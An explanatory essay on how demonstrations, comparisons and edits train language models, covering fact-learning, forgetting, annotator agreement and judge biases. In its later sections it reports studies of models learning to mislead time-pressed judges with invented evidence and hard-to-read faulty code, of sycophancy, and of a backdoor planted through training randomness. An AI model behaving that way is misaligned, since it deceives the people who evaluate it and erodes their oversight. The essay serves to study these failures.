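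Reward modelling was the hardest of Burns's tasks and the closest to the work of annotators who compare answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied it again in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using small Qwen models and data from the HelpSteer collections. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% within five days.

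The agents' methods generally used the student's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. That supports the view that the student already had much of the ability. But the 97% needs some caution, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to tune a method to one test. Another of the agents' methods had recovered 78% in the small-scale test, but when the researchers tried it on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, within the range of noise.

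### Poor demonstrations that someone has ranked

Robotics researchers found another way to train an agent that outperforms its demonstrator, by ranking the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started with a set of poor attempts ranked from worst to best. They trained a reward model on pairs of short clips from those attempts, then trained an agent to score highly on that model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with a reward model trained on people's choices.

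Suppose three attempts to make a simulated robot walk cover one, two and three metres. An imitator would learn to walk between one and three metres. A reward model that learns that farther is better can give ten metres a high score, although no attempt went that far, and an agent trained with it can then learn to walk farther than three metres. Earlier methods usually looked for a reward under which the demonstrations seemed nearly perfect, so maximising it did not push an agent to do better.

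The trained agents often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. For the robot tasks, however, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, not people, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. Brown and colleagues found that the method still worked when the ranking contained some errors. The main risk is that the reward model may learn to reward a feature that the higher-ranked examples share but that isn't the reason they were ranked higher. For example, if the better chat answers in a collection are also longer, the model may learn to reward length.

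Adding comparisons doesn't lift a model past its demonstrators if training still pushes it to copy them. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play video games using both demonstrations and comparisons. According to Brown and colleagues, the agents often performed much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons, because part of the loss always favoured the demonstrator's actions. RLHF has a milder version of this constraint. During reinforcement learning, Meta subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved away from its starting point. This made training more stable and discouraged the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, but it also limits how far the model can move from what it learned by imitation.

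Demonstrations may also contain more guidance than plain imitation uses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT can be understood as learning a hidden reward for every token. It recovers those rewards and uses them in reinforcement learning to improve the fine-tuned model further. If this method works widely, part of the limit comes from how developers use demonstrations rather than from the demonstrations themselves.

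### Which version of the ceiling survives

A model trained on demonstrations can sometimes surpass its demonstrator. Models have done so in chess, in simulations and on language tasks without learning from any comparisons. Meta's claim that the most skilled annotator sets the limit is wrong for the same reasons, although nobody has shown a chat model surpassing its best human writers through SFT alone.

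Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pulls a model towards the distribution of answers its writers produced, and the loss does not indicate which of those answers are better. The model can still end up better than its writers because their errors cancel out, because they know different things, or because it knew more than they did before fine-tuning. But it has no comparable way to correct a mistake that most of them share and that pretraining did not teach it to avoid. Comparisons between answers can show which are better, provided the judges recognise the better answer.

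Developers have reason to be careful about buying more demonstrations from the same people. A larger set covers more kinds of prompt, but it also makes the model a closer copy of its writers, and an exact copy is only as good as their average. Better writers would raise that average. Once the model's answers are as good as those of the writers a developer can afford, further demonstrations may pull it back towards their level.

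## Why can a good human answer be a poor training example?

An annotator's answer can be accurate, well organised and better than the average answer a model learns from, and still be poor training material, because the annotator usually doesn't know what that particular model has already learned. The answer may state facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, or leave out facts that it did. It may also use wording and structure that the model would almost never produce, so supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has to change the model a great deal before it can reproduce the answer.

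### Facts the writer knows and the model doesn't

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument about facts in a 2023 talk summarised by the news site The Decoder. He compared the knowledge a model gains in pretraining to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to turn that graph into answers. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". If the model met this fact in pretraining, it learns to state what it knows. Suppose another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the model never met this fact, it learns to answer when it has no basis for an answer. A reviewer would still approve the second demonstration, because it is correct.

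A writer can also know less than the model. Someone who has never heard of the film might reply that they aren't sure. If the model knows the title, imitating that reply teaches it to withhold the answer. Writers can't reliably avoid either mistake because they can't see what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from a larger model's answers.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and narrowed it to questions that a model must answer from memory. When a user supplies a text to summarise or translate, the facts are in the prompt, and a story doesn't need to be true. Goldberg argues that a model trained on an answer containing a fact it lacks may memorise that question and its answer, which does no harm but helps little. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make up answers.

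Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning here. The model tries its own answers, and invented ones, which are mostly wrong, earn low rewards over time. He suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. If those scores were 1, 0 and −3, an answer with probability *p* of being right would earn on average

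$$p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3$$

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75. The model would do best to answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right and decline otherwise, and annotators wouldn't need to know in advance which questions it should decline. But a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so both Schulman and Goldberg would still start with some demonstrations of declining to answer.

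This argument supports rewards tied to the truth, for which human rankings are only a rough substitute. Schulman noted that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better, but not how much more accurate it was. Annotators may also lack the information to check a claim, so the reward reflects "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One reader pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT tests, SFT models had made things up less than GPT-3 or the RLHF models. Another replied that SFT had beaten RLHF on this measure only at the largest model size, and by a small margin. OpenAI's measure covered tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about answers from memory. The other objection was that fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's weights, so it might store the new fact just as pretraining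 would.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, using short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

The researchers first had to find out which answers the model knew. They asked it each question in ten prompts, each with different worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened with 36% of the questions. At the other extreme, for 24% of the questions, the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts.

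The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown examples had clearly lowered its test accuracy. Accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

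The model also became worse at questions it used to answer reliably. On test questions where its most probable answer had always been right, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the peak and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. Each additional tenth of the training set made up of learned unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern for kinds of question absent from training. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company, which fits Schulman's idea that the model picks up a general habit of giving unsupported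 answers.

The best training examples were facts for which the model's most probable answer was sometimes, but not always, correct. Training only on these gave a peak accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for the facts the model knew most securely. An annotator cannot see which facts belong to which group.

The researchers also tested replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training examples were unknown to the model, it attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. The model declined some questions it could have answered, even though the researchers had matched the examples to its knowledge. An annotator who guesses at what the model knows would probably do worse. Accuracy on the attempted questions stayed at 61.8% after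 50 passes, so relabelling prevented the damage late in training.

The study tested only one model, on answers a few words long. The worst damage came after many more passes through the data than the two Meta used to fine-tune Llama 2. The number of passes is only a rough guide, because other training settings also affect how fast a model learns, but a developer who stops early may see little harm. Gekhman and colleagues add that Meta used such findings for Llama 3 by keeping its SFT examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

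*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings about the mechanism. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the replies in its training data to other questions it couldn't answer. This explains why relabelling helps. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a name the model has just learned as an answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

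An annotator who chooses between two of the model's own answers adds no new facts to the training data. Comparisons lose this advantage when the answers come from elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that methods such as DPO may also teach new facts when developers use pairs of answers prepared in advance, though they did not test this.

### Text the model would almost never write

The second mismatch can arise even when the writer and the model know the same things. Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem wrong half the time. In 40% of attempts it is right and sets out its working in one layout, and in 10% it is right and uses another. There are several ways to train it to be right every time:

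| Training answers | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers, in their usual mix | 0.69 |
| Correct answers, always in the second layout | 2.30 |
| Correct answers in a layout the model uses once in 1,000 attempts | 6.91 |

The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, the measure used earlier in the analysis of exact copying. All three sets of answers are equally correct, but the third requires a much larger change to the model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the general rule that, among all models that always answer correctly, the one that keeps the original model's own correct answers is closest to the original.

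The distance between a human answer and what the model would write matters because the model uses the same weights for everything. Changing how it writes mathematics can damage its programming or general knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. On-policy data, made from the current model's own answers, should reduce the risk. Demonstrations are off-policy because someone else wrote them.

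Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method offered between learning a new task and keeping existing abilities. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including programming and common sense. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at its new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

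The distance between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits. In the digit experiment, the network had to identify whether a digit was odd or even, and it could answer with any digit that was odd or even to match. The researchers could therefore calculate which set of correct labels was closest to what the network already did. The network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after reinforcement learning.

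Reinforcement learning differs from SFT by using the model's own answers and by penalising bad ones. In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalties, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from pairs of good and bad answers written in advance by other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Comparisons therefore protect a model's old abilities when they concern its own answers, but comparing gives little protection by itself.

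Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic. They used only correct demonstrations from a much larger Llama model. SFT on these answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, as did SFT on correct answers that the smaller model itself had generated once, before training. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

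This may explain why Llama 2's third RLHF version became worse at rhyming. Meta trained it on samples collected from the second version before training began.

### Does SFT have to cause forgetting?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting came from the training settings. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Researchers often choose it based only on performance on the new task. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared two sets of SFT settings. The model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities.

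They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT cause the most forgetting, a Llama model trained on general knowledge. They found an SFT setting that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate on the model's own earlier answers, which reduced forgetting but never reached the same score. Batch size may account for some of the disagreement, because smaller batches let the model take more small steps in the same number of passes through the data.

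The rebuttal weakens the claim that off-policy text inevitably causes forgetting, but demonstrations still have a practical disadvantage. Joshi and colleagues found that on-policy training avoided forgetting over a wider range of settings, although it too could cause forgetting when they tuned it only for the new task. A developer using SFT has to test the model's old abilities carefully while choosing settings. The tool-use test had only 97 questions, and the researchers used them both to select settings and to report results. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' demonstrations came from a model. Text written by people may be even further from what a small model would produce.

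*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tests how well SFT and reinforcement learning cope when the rules change in a card game and in a task of finding a route through streets. In the card game, a jack counted as 10 during training and 11 in the test. Models trained with SFT tended to keep applying the training rules, while those trained with reinforcement learning adapted better to the new ones. Reinforcement learning still needed some SFT first to make the format of the answers stable, much as in the cold-start experiments. A follow-up on models that process images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), aims to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT examples, so part of the difference may again lie in how developers use demonstrations.

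### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

A developer can also use a demonstration as a reference and train on the model's own text. Joshi and colleagues describe one method, self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and others proposed in 2026. The model first answers the prompt without the demonstration. A second copy of the model, the teacher, is given the demonstration and computes its own probabilities for each token in the first copy's answer. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the demonstration contains a better solution in an unfamiliar layout, the model can learn from the solution without reproducing the annotator's text word by word.

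Ordinary SFT was competitive with this method when Joshi and colleagues tuned both for old and new abilities together. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a related method. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with safety instructions in its prompt taught a 3-billion-parameter one. Training on the smaller model's own answers gave better results on the safety test than the off-policy version. It also kept the smaller model's score on a medical test at its original level, about four points above the off-policy version. In 2026, Xiaomi likewise trained a general model on its own answers when combining specialist models into it. Editing is a simpler compromise, since the annotator starts from the model's draft and keeps much of its wording.

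### Comparisons go out of date

A drawback of using the model's own answers is that they change as training proceeds. Meta could have ordered all of Llama 2's demonstrations before training started, but not all the comparisons, because the later models whose answers annotators would judge did not yet exist. It gathered new comparisons before each round instead.

Suppose an early model often breaks off mid-sentence. Annotators prefer the complete answers, and the reward model learns to score them higher. Once the assistant always finishes its sentences, completeness no longer distinguishes one answer from another. The answers might still differ in accuracy or tone, but the early comparisons contained much less information about those qualities.

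According to Touvron and colleagues, Meta began training its reward models on public comparisons, many of them between other models' answers or forum posts. It kept these in the training data after its own comparisons arrived because it saw no harm from them and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

If a program can check the answers, a developer can keep the examples up to date by generating and marking new ones at the start of every training pass, as Chen and colleagues did, and pay only for computing. But each update requires another round of annotation if people have to judge the answers.

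The value of a demonstration can change from one model to the next. Gekhman and colleagues define an unknown fact relative to one model, so a developer who filters demonstrations by their method would have to generate 170 answers per question again for each newly pretrained model. A later model may have learned facts that an earlier one lacked, which would make some old demonstrations safer to use.

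## Is judging an answer easier than writing one?

When a developer buys comparisons between answers, it needs annotators to recognise the better one, often when they couldn't have written it themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind, assumes that for many tasks people want done, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

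On the Latent Space podcast, Scialom asked the hosts to take five seconds to think of a haiku about language models. He said he was terrible at writing poems but could still tell which of two he preferred. Similarly, a doctor who sometimes misdiagnoses patients can easily say which of two diagnoses is better. Scialom concluded that he could annotate data "beyond my own skills at creating them".

"Easier" can mean that judging takes less time than writing, or that people can judge work they could never produce. At the speeds assumed earlier, judging a long chat answer is 2.7 times as fast as writing one, while judging a short summary saves almost no time. Scialom's haiku example illustrates the second meaning, which matters more once a model writes better than its annotators. But a reader's preference mostly determines whether a poem is good, and it is a less reliable guide to a diagnosis,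 because a doctor can prefer one that turns out to be wrong.

### Tasks that are easy to check

For some tasks, judging an answer is plainly easier than writing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the examples of sudoku and crosswords, which take many attempts to solve but very little effort to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes little time.

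Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he worked at OpenAI, extends the principle to less clear-cut cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time assessing a person's work than the person spends doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and dismissals would be close to random if these assessments were uninformative.

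His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

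The committees' 77% agreement overstates their reliability, because committees reject most papers and would often agree by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree only 50% of the time. The committees therefore covered about 39% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, and InstructGPT's annotators, who agreed 73% of the time, covered 46%. The reviews do contain information and took roughly one-eightieth as much work as the writing, but they are no more reliable than ordinary annotation.

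Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a file contains an encrypted dog. Buyers can't test food supplements without laboratory equipment, and he notes that the market for them is full of poor products.

### Objections to the general claim

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the claim that judging is easier than writing seems true largely because of the examples people choose. Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and most believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. But this definition excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no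 procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, replied that people who delegate work don't have to decide every case. If he asks for a program that stops and gets one he can't follow, he can send it back and ask for another. Annotators do something similar when they prefer an answer whose reasoning they can follow. Their choices teach the model to write answers that look easy to check, which is useful as long as they really are.

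Wentworth says in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He adds that a customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor can't readily tell whether it does what they want or has security holes. Formal verification tools can check code against an exact specification, but he says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code.

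In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, readers objected that Wentworth had attacked a different claim. The claim in dispute is that judging is easier than making, which can be true even when judging is hard. A chair may have hidden faults, but it is still easier to find out that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth answered that he often sat at his desk for hours before his neck hurt, and then had to work out that the screen was at an awkward height. He thinks the qualities that are easy to judge, such as comfort in the first minute, seldom include all the ones that matter.

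Chat annotation has the same difficulty. An annotator who prefers the more sympathetic of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation can see its tone and length, but never learns how the presentation went. Training on such comparisons can improve the qualities annotators notice while leaving others unchanged, or making them worse if the two conflict.

Wentworth and Christiano disagree most about what happens when a system searches for whatever a judge will approve. Wentworth argues that only a tiny fraction of the documents that look good to a judge are good, so a search for documents that look good will mostly find bad ones. Christiano thinks this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to people trying to impress a judge and doesn't account for the judge's skill. He thinks the success of delegation depends on how well people can evaluate the work.

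Their dispute concerns research by future AI systems, but reinforcement learning on a reward model already searches for answers that the reward model scores highly. Leike accepts part of the objection, saying that work built to deceive a judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His example is someone who plants a hidden fault in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. An evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

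### How often annotators agree

Agreement between annotators gives a rough measure of how well people judge. If two annotators choose independently and each picks the better answer with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving this for *p* gives the last column of the table.

| Judges | Material | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each judge |
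|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers with one another, 2020 | Summaries | 73% | 84% |
| OpenAI's annotators with its researchers, 2020 | Summaries | 77% | 87% |
| InstructGPT's annotators with one another, 2022 | Customers' requests | 73% | 84% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers, 2022 | Assistant conversations | 63% | 75% |
| GDPval's professional graders with one another, 2025 | Work products | 71% | 82% |

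The two 2020 figures come from Stiennon and colleagues, who spent a great deal of time training and monitoring their annotators. Those annotators matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the researchers matched one another's. The 63% comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which Anthropic trained and monitored annotators less. Comparisons with 63% agreement can still train a useful model, because a reward model averages over many choices. If three annotators who were each right 75% of the time voted independently on every pair, the majority would be right about 84% of the time, but the labels would cost three times as much.

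The last column needs caution, partly because the crowdworkers and researchers were probably not equally reliable. Two annotators can also disagree without either being wrong, because they want different things from an answer. If annotators all favour longer answers, they will often agree but share a mistake that averaging can't remove.

The experienced professionals in the last row agreed about as often as InstructGPT's annotators, but on a harder task. Expert judges can therefore be almost as noisy as paid generalists when the work is difficult enough, though their expertise may still help.

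### When the answers become alike

Touvron and colleagues reported that Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators on 80.7% of the pairs with a clear preference and 54.7% of the close ones. A prediction that matches a two-way choice 80.7% of the time carries about 0.29 bits of information about it, roughly 46 times as much as one that matches 54.7% of the time. These figures don't show why agreement was lower on close pairs. Annotators may have chosen almost at random when they saw little difference, or they may have noticed differences that the reward model had not learned to detect.

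As a model improves, more pairs of its answers are close in quality. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the scores of a model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 2. Two answers then differ by 2.26 on average, and annotators choose the better one from a pair with that gap 91% of the time. If training reduces the standard deviation to 1, the average gap shrinks and annotators choose the better answer at that gap 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.25, they do so 57% of the time.

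RLHF narrows the range of quality in a model's answers by design, since it removes the worst ones first. The annotator then has to find a subtle error in one of two good replies, or decide which advice would work better.

Collecting more votes on each pair can recover some of the lost information, but it quickly becomes expensive. If each annotator picked the better answer 55% of the time, a developer would need about 100 independent votes to match the accuracy of one annotator who was right 84% of the time. Meta's harder prompts and its use of two model variants were cheaper ways to keep the answers distinguishable.

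### What judges reward by mistake

Length is the most familiar bias. Annotators often prefer longer answers, partly because they contain more useful detail. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over a supervised model on the datasets they studied. The measured improvement was therefore a poor guide to how much the content had improved.

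A small bias in the comparisons can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose that, between equally good answers, annotators choose the one that is 100 words longer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. If the reward model learns to add 0.2 for every extra 100 words, an answer that is 500 words longer scores a full point higher, and the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer it 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then strongly pushes the model to make every answer longer, even though no annotator compared answers that differed by 500 words.

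*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons were also more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that repeated the user's mistake over a correct one.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write more or less assertively and asked annotators to mark factual errors. In the assertive answers, the annotators found fewer errors than a more careful check did.

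These studies look at preferences that annotators already had, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained to win annotators' approval. The model answered programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known correct answers, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's answers, but the model was correct no more often than before.

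The judges had also become worse at catching mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and by 18 on the programming problems. On the passages, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

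Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Training rewarded whatever the judges approved, and under time pressure they approved convincing errors. More time would probably have helped them, since the passages contained the right answers. But paid annotators usually work under time pressure too, so the same problem could arise in ordinary comparison work. The result also supports Wentworth's side of the argument, because training the model on judgments like theirs made the judges less accurate.

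### Work that takes almost as long to check as to do

Judging an answer instead of writing one can save less time when the work requires expertise. *LLM verification* (2025) lists four things that take a lot of effort to verify: whether the treatment in a medical paper works, whether an academic paper is of high quality, whether a human-written proof is sound, and whether code meets its specification. Running a program on one test takes little effort by comparison, but passing that test doesn't establish that the program meets its whole specification.

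In the GDPval benchmark, professionals needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review one attempt at it. A comparison requires at least two attempts, so at that rate it would take roughly 218 minutes, more than half the time needed to do the work. A developer would pay a lawyer or an engineer for those 218 minutes and learn only which attempt was better, while 404 minutes would have bought a finished document. OpenAI's graders were faster, at a little over an hour per comparison, but the benchmark supplied them with a finished professional version to set beside the model's.

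Judges do better when they can test an answer, and Leike leaves open how much of their advantage over writers would remain if they couldn't. Reviewers normally run a program to see whether it works. If they suspect that it contains something harmful, they have to read it before running it, and Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. Annotators comparing chat answers often can't test them either, for example when the answers give medical or financial advice.

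### Help for judges

A judge who can't find a mistake unaided may still recognise it when someone points it out. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people will struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a model because they are poor at finding subtle bugs, but that checking whether a bug is real is much easier once another model has pointed to it. Christiano made the same point to Wentworth about security, where showing that a program has no holes is very hard but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy.

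In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Leike, who worked on the study, was surprised the effect was so large, because the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. He suggested that the annotators might not have been very careful, or that even a modest model is good at finding random flaws. If carelessness was the main cause, paying annotators to spend longer could have produced some of the same gain.

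The researchers also checked whether a model can detect flaws that it fails to mention, by comparing how well it could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well it could describe the flaws. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small but did not shrink in larger models. A critic helps a judge only with the flaws it describes, so a gap that persisted in much stronger models would limit how much critics could help.

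McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, annotators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, which can waste an annotator's time or lead them to reject a correct program. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

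In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about stories that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The setting was favourable because the debaters could quote the story and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Judges who heard two opposing models were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than judges advised by one. Judges who began with mistaken beliefs gained less than the others.

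Developers now also let models do much of the judging. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the professional graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Repeated votes, like the 32 per pair that Banerjee and colleagues collected in 2026, cheaply average out a model's random errors, but they don't remove its preference for certain styles, because every vote comes from the same model.

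### The ceiling on comparisons

Comparisons therefore have a ceiling of their own, which depends on the judge and on the best answer the model can sample. A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, a share *s* of the model's answers are right, and a judge who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the right one with probability *j*. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers teach the model nothing about correctness. Among all pairs, the share in which the right answer wins, minus the share in which the wrong answer wins, is

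$$\text{net signal} = 2s(1-s)(2j-1)$$

| Model's answers that are right | Judge's accuracy | Net signal per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 98% | 84% | 2.7 |
| 2% | 84% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 50% | 45% | −5 |

When the model is right 98% of the time, both answers in a pair are usually right, so annotators read 100 pairs for a net gain of fewer than three useful choices. When it is right 2% of the time, both answers are wrong in 96 pairs out of 100, and choosing the less bad one doesn't show the model how to do the task. A developer then has to get a correct answer elsewhere, for example by paying someone to repair a draft.

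Training can raise the limit set by sampling. After training on the first comparisons, the model may produce better answers that it would almost never have given before, and annotators can compare those. Judge error slows this progress by reducing the gain from best-of-*n*, but comparisons still favor right answers as long as *j* is above one half. In the last row, wrong answers are slightly more convincing than right ones, as can happen after a model has trained against hurried judges, so each additional comparison makes the model less accurate.

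## What does an edit add to a ranking?

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a short history of the Eiffel Tower, and an annotator compares two drafts. The first contains one false sentence, which says the city always intended the tower to be permanent. The second makes the same claim and also gets the opening year wrong. The annotator rightly chooses the first. Training then favours that draft, including its false sentence, and neither choice would have supplied the correct fact.

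The comparison is still somewhat useful. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the less incorrect one, and that a model can learn from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are wrong. In this example, the model would learn something about the year but nothing about the city's plans.

Developers can also discard pairs in which neither answer is valid. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia removed every pair that even one annotator had marked this way. These cases aren't rare even with strong models. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three annotators compare two answers to each of 50 general prompts. The answers came from models based on the same 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model. For six of the prompts, at least one annotator rejected both answers.

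Throwing away bad answers tends to remove the hardest prompts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta filtered programming data for Llama 3 by keeping only answers that an earlier version of the model had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. An annotator can likewise keep a difficult prompt in the data by editing a bad answer.

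### Llama 3's edit step

As with Llama 2, the annotator chose between answers from two models and rated the strength of the preference on a four-step scale. Meta then encouraged the annotator to improve the chosen answer, either by editing the text directly or by telling the model what was wrong and letting it revise the answer. This produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third.

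The conversations varied a good deal by type of task:

| Type of task | Turns per conversation | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 4.1 | 36 | 271 |
| Programming | 3.2 | 114 | 463 |
| Other languages | 1.8 | 77 | 421 |
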